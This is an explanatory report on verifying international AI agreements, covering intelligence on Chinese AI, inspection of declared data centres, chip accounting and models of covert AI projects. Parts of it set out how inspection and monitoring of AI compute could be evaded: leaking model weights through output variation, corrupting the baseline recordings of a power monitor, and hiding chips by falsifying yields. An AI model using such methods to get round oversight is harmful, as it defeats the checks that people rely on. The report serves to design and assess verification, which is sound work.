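American intelligence agencies publish much less about foreign AI than they probably know. Their main public statement is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in March 2026. It calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and concludes that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It cites China's large pool of talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships as the reasons for its progress in spreading AI. It also predicts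 that China will work faster to reduce its dependence on the United States in semiconductors and AI.

The passages on AI and chips in ODNI's assessment give no figures for China's chip production or computing power and do not mention EUV, although Reuters had described the prototype three months earlier. These omissions don't mean that the agencies knew nothing about the prototype or disbelieved the report. The assessment focuses mainly on threats during the following year, and a machine still years from producing chips could fall outside it. ODNI also offers policymakers more information in classified settings.

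Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds that AI is far more prominent in the 2026 US intelligence assessment than in the previous two. In 2025, as Dawn reported, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 they stated the aim without "almost certainly". They may have dropped the phrase because they had become more confident, or an editor may have shortened the sentence. The Cipher Brief attributes the 2025 wording about a national strategy to the 2026 assessment, which shows how easily readers can mistake old wording for a new judgement.

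Official statements can also mislead when read too closely. The director of national intelligence's written statement to the Senate (Gabbard, 2026) includes the words "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", followed by the risks of using AI widely. The sentence makes more sense with a "not" after "does", but an analyst in Beijing who took it literally might conclude that American intelligence expected China to overtake the United States.

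The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, would require the government to report how many chips Chinese designers had produced in the previous year, of what types, and how many they were likely to produce in the next, along with the performance of their best servers. The report would be a useful check on private estimates of Huawei's output, but unless officials had better sources than private analysts, they too would lack yield figures and memory counts.

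### Proposals for collecting more

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues in a 2026 report that the United States needs better intelligence on foreign AI. Its main concern is that AI companies may soon automate much of their own research, which could speed up progress with little visible warning.

Recommendation 5 calls on the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to collect more intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, computer systems and semiconductor companies. The agencies would set up a joint organisation at a single site, under common leadership, and hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect. Analysts would have access to all the raw reports from informants and intercepts on Chinese technology, and would warn senior officials about imminent risks, evasion of export controls and broken commitments. The agencies would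 also help American AI companies detect and mislead industrial spies, which recalls Weiss's use of the Farewell papers.

Giving analysts the raw reports could help in a case like Shenzhen, where one analyst might have the patents and another might have an informant's account. It would also put informants in more danger, because more people would see material that could identify them. It would not prevent every failure, since the analysts who underestimated the Soviet bomb had the Bitterfeld report and set it aside.

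In Recommendation 12, IFP asks the intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and what they use it for, without relying on those competitors' cooperation. IFP compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material in support of international inspectors. One reason for the recommendation is that technical checks at declared data centres are of little use if the other side has large undeclared ones. Another is that governments may want an agreement before those checks are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verifying.

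IFP lists five methods: informants, intercepted communications, satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain accounting. Images and supply-chain accounting reveal little about how a rival uses its computing power. The agencies would have to learn that mostly from intercepts and informants, so recommendation 12 would work much better if they had already carried out recommendation 5.

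## Inspection of declared sites without exposing their secrets

Intelligence agencies can sometimes find a data centre without learning what its chips are computing. An inspector with unrestricted access to the building could learn much more, but she might also see model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. To check a rule, she may need only a narrow answer, such as whether the operator trained a model with more computing than an agreement allows. It is difficult to give her that answer without revealing anything else, and nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades.

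### The nuclear information barrier

A state that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it hands over are real warheads. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but they would also reveal how the weapon is built. The usual solution is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as a layer of electronics or software that hides the secret measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The device may check for attributes that real warheads have, though a list of those attributes could be secret too. It may instead compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides have accepted as genuine.

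Both sides have to trust the information barrier. The owner worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector worries that it has a hidden switch that makes it show "pass". *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that the barrier therefore moves the problem of verification from the warhead to the barrier itself. One partial remedy is to build several identical barriers and let the inspector pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

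Some physicists have tried to avoid relying on trusted electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of a method in which nobody measures the secret. The owner loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the image that a real warhead should produce. The inspector decides at random which set goes on the template and which on the object under test. If both are genuine, each adds its image to the negative, producing a uniform image that reveals nothing. An owner who prepares a special negative to match a dummy has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and a 99.9% chance over ten rounds.

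A data centre is harder to check than a warhead because its work changes from second to second, so inspectors have no single template to compare it against. But computers can repeat a calculation, and cryptography can make any later change to a digital record detectable without revealing the record itself.

### Declaring the work and fixing the record

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four colleagues propose that an inspection start with operators declaring their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for, including the models, data and code. The models, data and code would stay inside secure hardware that runs agreed tests on them, so the inspector would not read them. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so universities and small firms would mostly be exempt.

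The operator then commits to its records by giving the inspector a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If the operator later changes a record, its hash will no longer match the one the inspector holds. However, the operator can also hash a false record, so the inspector still needs evidence of what the computers did.

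Network traffic can provide some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device placed on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. It hashes all the data that passes and sends the inspector only the hashes. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

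The design deals with the trust problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. Glass splitters divide the light in the fibre-optic cables, so each side gets a copy of the signal without being able to alter it. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the operator has not changed them. To block hidden messages, the device also overwrites the parts of the traffic that could carry them with random numbers. Neither side controls these numbers, because each commits to one before seeing the other's and the device combines the two.

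The purpose of all this is to stop an operator from secretly training a model in a declared data centre and sending it out. Some leakage remains because an AI model's answers can vary slightly when the same calculation is repeated, and an operator could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

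200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in a little over two days, though this is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software that does this for its V4 model. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow to move a model. But a secret experiment may need to send out only one bit, to tell the researchers whether a new method worked. Traffic monitoring is therefore much better at keeping secret models from leaving a site than at preventing secret research.

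### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check whether a record is true by repeating part of the work. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. An inspector's program can start from one checkpoint, re-run the declared training and check whether this produces the next one.

The tests would take place in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspector's side would supply and guard the chips to prevent the operator from rigging the results, while the operator's side would control everything that leaves the building to prevent the inspector from taking the model. If each test outputs only a pass or a fail, it reveals at most one bit, so a thousand tests reveal at most a thousand bits. That is negligible compared with the size of a model's weights, but it could be enough to identify a customer or a military use. The two sides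 would therefore have to limit what the inspector can test for, as well as what the tests output.

Inspectors do not need to re-run everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, then:

probability of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one record in a thousand is false. The chance that a single check misses is 0.999, and the chance that 3,200 checks all miss is 0.999^3200, or about 4%. The inspector therefore has about a 96% chance of catching the operator, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

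| Share of records that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | With 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% |

The formula holds if a re-run always exposes a false record. If it does so half the time, the 96% falls to 80%. Sampling also works badly when just one part of the record is false. An operator could join pieces of two real training runs and present them as one, so that only the join is false. If the record has 10,000 stretches and the inspector re-runs 100, she has a 1% chance of picking the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computation and cover every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

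The operator may also write code that fakes the calculation, for example by loading finished weights. Requiring the operator to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order makes a fake much harder to prepare. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defences, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

Tampered chips are another danger. If the inspector re-runs the work on the same type of chip that the operator used, a hidden flaw in the design could falsify both results. She could ask the operator to convert the code to run on chips from a supplier she trusts, or simulate the suspect chip in software. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that simulation costs around 10,000 times as much as normal computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

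Even if every record is true, the operator may have left some work out. Inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done. If a site has 100,000 chips and the declared work accounts for 90% of their time, the remainder is equivalent to 10,000 chips working full-time, enough for a large secret project. Getting the remainder much lower is difficult because chip utilisation ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software.

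### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group these checks, along with some that rely on people, into six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Researchers have often broken such features, and many flaws are permanent |
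| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips or servers | Covering every link may require redesigned equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors re-run samples | Measurements from outside a chip are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within agreed limits | Staff may lie convincingly |
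| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without the operator's help | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The chip features would reveal the most about what a chip is doing, but are the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. If inspectors found a permanent flaw in four million AI chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of this risk because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing data centres.

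The last three layers need little new technology. Under a treaty's whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. To protect trade secrets, it would accept only information about possible violations.

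The strength of such a programme depends on how many people know about the violation. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95% with 300 people (roughly the number OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4) and 18% with 20. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely in a frightened workforce. The number of people who know may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

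Several of the six layers can fail for the same reason. A government that confines a violation to 20 loyal people weakens the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the recruitment of spies at once. A violator can also choose how to cheat. If inspectors had a 99% chance of detecting false records but only a 20% chance of detecting an undeclared data centre, a sensible violator would build the data centre rather than falsify records.

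### Hardware, access and time

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. Even under these assumptions, they think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years with a serious effort, though not today. One of their schemes needs simple verification devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential tests.

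Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on physical access, which can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could enter data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

| Proposal | Hardware | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart: inspections | Cameras | Inspectors enter and count chips | Could start immediately |
| Scher and Thiergart: bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing equipment | Physical access, but no access to code | Little development needed |
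| Scher and Thiergart: secure processor beside each chip | New processors in tamper-resistant cases | The chip's memory and connections | Under two years to design and test, then installation |
| Baker and colleagues: layers based on people | None | Staff | Little preparation |
| Baker and colleagues: technical layers | Taps, sensors or new chips, possibly millions | Confidential tests of models, data and code | After substantial research |
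| Harack and colleagues | Simple devices and a jointly verified data centre | Confidential tests of computing | A few years of serious effort |

Bandwidth limits would let inspectors restrict what chips can do without seeing the work itself. Inspectors would allow a group of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte of text a second. To train a model of 100 billion parameters with other groups, it might have to exchange 200 gigabytes of updates at a time, which would take more than two days at that speed. Developers are trying to find ways to train with much smaller or less frequent exchanges, which would make the limit less effective.

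According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates of what it would take to build checks into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". They vary partly because the hardware would have to resist tampering by a state. An intelligence agency with the chips in its own building may be able to defeat a device that would catch a dishonest company.

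Classified sites are the hardest to inspect. A military would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors or their devices into a data centre that it uses for intelligence or weapons, however good the information barrier. States could exempt such sites and keep civilian AI computing away from them, but exempting even 5% of a million chips would leave 50,000 outside the agreement. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons themselves, even after five years of work.

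### What engineers have built by late 2026

The most complete published test of power monitoring covers a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, answered prompts or trained a model. A program learned the current patterns of the permitted work and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

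The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but it would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Kimpson's model also had 168 million parameters, while frontier models are far larger and run across many chips at once. He did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise to evade it.

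The test also exposed a weakness in the method. The inspector learns what permitted work looks like by recording it on the operator's own chips, and the operator may be running something else at the time. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms, so the inspector would have had no warning. An information barrier has the same weakness, because its template is useful only if it is genuine.

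Kimpson summarises two other experiments from 2026, which trained programs on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate on ordinary work, but detection fell as low as 43% when work was disguised in a way that the examples didn't include. One team added a second test, which brought its detection rate back to at least 98%.

Confidential tests of AI models have reached the pilot stage. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. This is the closest existing AI equivalent of the information barrier. However, the parties were cooperating, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the feature is probably not secure against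 every state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier finding that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would allow this.

The traffic-hashing device exists only as a design and a partial software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The jointly trusted data centre, on which most of the confidential checks depend, is also only a proposal.

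### Prototypes and a verifiable data centre

IFP estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and noted that most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. Five of its recommendations to the US government are meant to change this.

Recommendation 7 is to set up an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to decide what inspectors need to verify and to fund the engineering. Under Recommendation 8, the consortium would give researchers access to AI hardware to test and even break. A rack of the newest equipment can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions, which is more than most university groups can afford.

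Under recommendation 9, the consortium would run prize competitions. In one, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the checks against people trying to defeat them, which Kimpson's experiment did only in part.

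Recommendation 10 is to build a complete verifiable data centre and have American intelligence agencies, among others, look for ways to evade its checks. The project would show whether the separate parts work together at a reasonable cost. Recommendation 11 is for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund complete prototypes and for the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science.

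IFP cites Project Vela as the precedent for the DARPA programme. Vela developed ways to detect nuclear tests, which the United States used to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 partial test ban. Vela's satellites could watch for Soviet explosions from space, but inspection devices would have to sit inside Chinese data centres. China would have good reason to distrust equipment designed by an American consortium and tested by American spies, just as a warhead's owner distrusts the inspector's electronics. An American prototype could show that a method works, but China would probably want to examine the design, build some of the devices itself and take others apart. IFP separately recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Those talks would have to start well before the designs were final.

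## Models of covert AI projects: finding sites and chips that were never declared

Checks at declared data centres cannot catch a government that trains its models elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. They can test correctness by visiting the listed sites. To test completeness, they have to search for anything undeclared, and finding nothing cannot fully prove that the declaration is complete. The best-documented attempt to test completeness took place in South Africa.

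### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and soon afterwards declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. South Africa did not mention the six nuclear weapons it had built and taken apart. The rules did not require it to, because the declaration covered the uranium a country had, not its past use.

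The agency had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had ever enriched. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with more of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, and waste with less. It neither creates nor destroys any, so the books should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

Inspectors reviewed years of operating records from the plant that had supplied the weapons and questioned people who had run it. An early calculation did not balance. Much of the doubt was about the waste, which the operators had measured less carefully than the product. After more work, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

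"Consistent with" allows for some error. If a plant has made 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium and inspectors can reconstruct its output to within 5%, the uncertainty is 50 kg. Each South African bomb contained about 55 kg, so paperwork alone could hardly rule out one hidden weapon. The South African government helped by letting inspectors visit places it had not declared, including the shafts it had dug for nuclear tests, although it had destroyed its weapon designs. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

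Reconstruction can also show that a declaration is false. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in a small amount. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so they knew the declaration was false. They couldn't determine how much plutonium was missing from it because North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites.

The IAEA gained wider rights after Iraq enriched uranium in secret while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared places, and the agency began to use intelligence from member states. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, also requires countries that accept it to report on uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places in those countries, usually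 at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. An AI treaty could copy the short-notice visits and broader reporting, but not the wipes, because AI chips leave behind no comparable residue.

### A balance sheet for chips

Inspectors could draw up a similar balance for AI chips:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how many AI chips outsiders can trace today without a treaty. Using Epoch AI's data, it counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most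 of these are probably in ordinary commercial use and not deliberately hidden.

A treaty would improve the count, because Nvidia and its distributors could open their sales records, and identifying numbers on chips would let inspectors match sales to machines. But a 5% error in 20.2 million would still be about a million chips. Waste may again be the least reliable part of the count, because a government could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, so inspectors would have to see the scrap.

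*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends heavily on such a count. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine supply records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect buildings.

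*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that the suppliers of these components could reveal a hidden site. Inspectors could also check declared data centres for hidden rooms. According to the paper, these methods would probably not work well against a site that is underwater or otherwise well concealed, if its staff keep good security.

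### Why follow chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating on chips because training can be spread across many small sites, few factories make chips, and chips are closer than buildings to what a treaty is meant to control. Inspectors would find each chip once, at the factory or through a declaration, and then keep it under observation.

Cameras could do the second job at existing sites. Future chips could instead help prove their own location by answering coded messages from servers around the world. No signal can travel faster than light, or about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A delayed answer could make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another computer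 near the server can then answer in its place.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar preference by asking what happens as AI development needs fewer chips. Inspectors can still watch each chip at a monitored site, although they have to watch more of them, and can still follow each new chip from the factory. Finding hidden chips becomes intractable first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. That seems optimistic, because many ordinary data centres are larger.

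If inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Any stock they missed could not grow, and it would shrink as chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such tracking is technically possible, not whether governments would accept it. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which a determined government could buy in bulk and modify.

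### Secret fabs and false yields

Chip tracking works only if inspectors know about every factory that makes AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, and will be for some years, because these factories have to be so large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few firms that supply advanced processors, memory and EUV machines.

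That would be much harder in China, where outsiders disagree about who owns some of the fabs. If China's EUV prototype leads to a machine that can make chips, tracking ASML's customers will no longer be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help with imported machines but much less with those made in China.

A government might not need a secret fab, because it could divert chips from a known one and report a lower yield. Diverting 1,000 wafers a month would provide 51,000 dies a month, using the earlier estimate of about 51 working dies per wafer for Huawei's newest design. With two dies per chip and a fifth of packages failing, that makes about 245,000 chips a year, or roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents. In three and a half years, the hidden stock would reach about half a million H100-equivalents. If the fab processed 20,000 such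 wafers a month, it could hide the loss by reporting a yield of 33% instead of the true 35%.

Inspectors inside the fab might notice a difference of two percentage points if they counted parts at each stage of production, kept cameras on the exits and watched workers destroy the defective dies. They would need the same access at the plants that make the memory and join it to the processors, for a second count to compare with the first. For China, then, chip tracking depends on inspectors getting into the factories, and Chinese officials would worry about what else the inspectors might learn there.

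### How many chips might escape?

A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's treaty. This range covers chips that governments hide before the treaty starts and graphics cards that someone modifies for AI. It is not based on a calculation, and the researcher admits that nobody knows the real number.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American group that writes detailed scenarios, published *AI 2040*, which describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million.

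The model behind the scenario estimates how many chips China could divert if it started a year before the deal. In a list of open questions posted under *Plan A* the next day, the AI Futures Project gives the estimate as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, three times as many as the covert project has in the scenario. The group notes that the median does not yet account for the chance that someone detects the project, which may explain some of the difference.

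| Estimate | Hidden or unaccounted for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips | No known owner today, without a treaty |
| MIRI researcher | 10,000–500,000 H100-equivalents | Personal guess, with a treaty |
| AI Futures Project, model | 200,000–2.8 million | 80% range, if the world has 200 million |
| AI Futures Project, scenario | 500,000 | Assumption in a story |

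The model's result depends on conditions that favour the inspectors. It assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips only a year in advance. A government that foresaw a treaty earlier could hide more. The estimate also counts a diversion as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it, even if American analysts strongly suspect it.

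Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The remaining 1% of 200 million is 2 million, close to the top of the model's range. A government planning to cheat also might not declare all the data centres it could.

### What a hidden stock could do

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If hidden chips ran at 40% of that speed and worked together perfectly, they would need the following times to reach 10²⁴ operations, or to match the 3.5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 3:

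| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 1,700 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 20 days |

These figures help explain the limit of 16 chips, since a group that small would take years to break the rule. The number of chips in the MIRI researcher's range is small compared with the world's stock, but it would be enough to break the rule within days. The violation might not be dangerous by itself, since DeepSeek's R1, now an ordinary product, took about four times the forbidden amount of computing. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and because better algorithms reduce the amount each year.

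A covert project could obtain many of those algorithms from others. In *AI 2040*, developers must publish their research so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert project can read it too. The plan therefore limits research on algorithms, which can leak, and lets the number of chips grow, because new chips stay in monitored buildings. A covert project could also steal a finished model's weights or distil a rival's model, and the AI Futures Project lists both among its open problems. In the scenario, governments quickly become confident that they have stopped such theft, and the group admits that the plan needs them to become confident eventually.

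People are harder to copy. The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. Governments could keep track of 500 people, and others might notice their absence if a covert project recruited many of them. But a project would need fewer of them if AI systems did much of the research, and many of its experiments could be small, as in the cases Scher cites.

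### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it started to cheat, to reach the capability that an agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. An agreement gives useful warning only if:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

How quickly inspectors find a covert project depends on whether their methods fail independently. Suppose they use five methods, such as chip accounting, satellite images, electricity data, informants and intercepts, and each has a 30% chance of exposing the project in a given year. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 83%. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%.

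The truth is probably somewhere in between, and why the methods fail matters as much as how often. Suppose one covert project in five is so well run that no method will ever find it. Each method must then have a 37.5% chance of finding each of the other projects to keep its average at 30%.

| How the five methods fail | Found within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 83% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
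| All together, with a new chance each year | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Always, against one project in five | 72% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, searching for longer soon stops helping. A project that has gone undetected for three years is almost certainly one that the methods cannot find, so it is very likely to go undetected in the fourth. Adding a sixth method would help only if it relied on something different, such as the project's suppliers when the other five rely on its staff and building.

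Breakout time is even less certain, because it depends on which capability matters. If a treaty banned runs of 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 hidden chips would take three days to complete one. No inspector could respond in that time, so the treaty would have to prevent states from hiding the chips.

The AI Futures Project worries more about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems at increasing speed. Its best guess is that a project with ten times less computing for research would go through this six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for every further tenfold reduction, a project with *r* times less computing is slower by:

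slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r)

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much computing power and, according to the formula, would be about 62 times slower. The table shows how long the covert project would need to do what an open project using all 100 million would do in one year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years at 3.5 times slower | At 6 times | At 8 times |
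|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 29 | 126 | 274 |
| 500,000 | 18 | 62 | 120 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 26 | 44 |
| 2.8 million | 7 | 16 | 25 |

If these estimates are roughly right, inspectors would have years to find a covert project, and even detection methods that tend to fail together would probably be enough. But the estimates extend a rule about tenfold differences to differences of several hundredfold. They also scale with the time the open project is assumed to need. If it would need only three months, the largest covert project would need between about two and six years. The estimates also assume that both projects start from the same point and that the covert one gets no more outside help. Anything it later stole from the open projects would shorten its time.

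The comparison also depends on the open projects continuing to grow. A hidden stock of half a million chips falls further behind each year if everyone else keeps building, but it becomes more valuable under a complete halt, when the rest of the world stops adding chips. The AI Futures Project reports a criticism from Tom Davidson, who thinks letting the number of chips grow is dangerous too. If the deal collapsed, governments could quickly turn a huge stock of chips, which he compares to dry tinder, to the research the deal had forbidden. The group says it would like to see a version of the plan that limits chips instead, which might be easier to enforce.

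### Doubts about the models

Counting chips would matter much less if someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI. In a discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the scenario, one critic argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic would restrict the publication of AI research and put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing.

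Defenders of the plan reply that most progress in algorithms depends on large experiments, and one put the share at about 90%. This could be true even though many innovations were found to need only a few chips, if the most valuable ones needed many, but nobody has shown that they did. The AI Futures Project itself asks for more research on how much a limit on large experiments would slow progress, and says the plan may need to limit chips as well if the effect is small.

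A reader raised a related objection to the estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents. The reader assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, in which case that much hardware could run well over a million simulated brains. The comparison is shaky, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs or how to write a program that simulates one. But it does show that, at the group's own median estimate, hardware may not be what limits a covert project.

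Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing their analysis, and the group thinks further work could improve it significantly. Most of the uncertainty in its estimate of a sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. By 2040, the governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, but they rely partly on dependable lie detectors and on AI auditors that can check secret work without revealing it. Without those inventions, the group still thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of half a million chips, though it is less sure.

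## Theory of arms control: when secrecy prevents an agreement

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could often save them money and they could let in inspectors to prove that they were complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. The access that lets a rival confirm a state's compliance may also show the rival how to attack that state or out-arm it.

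### The condition for an agreement

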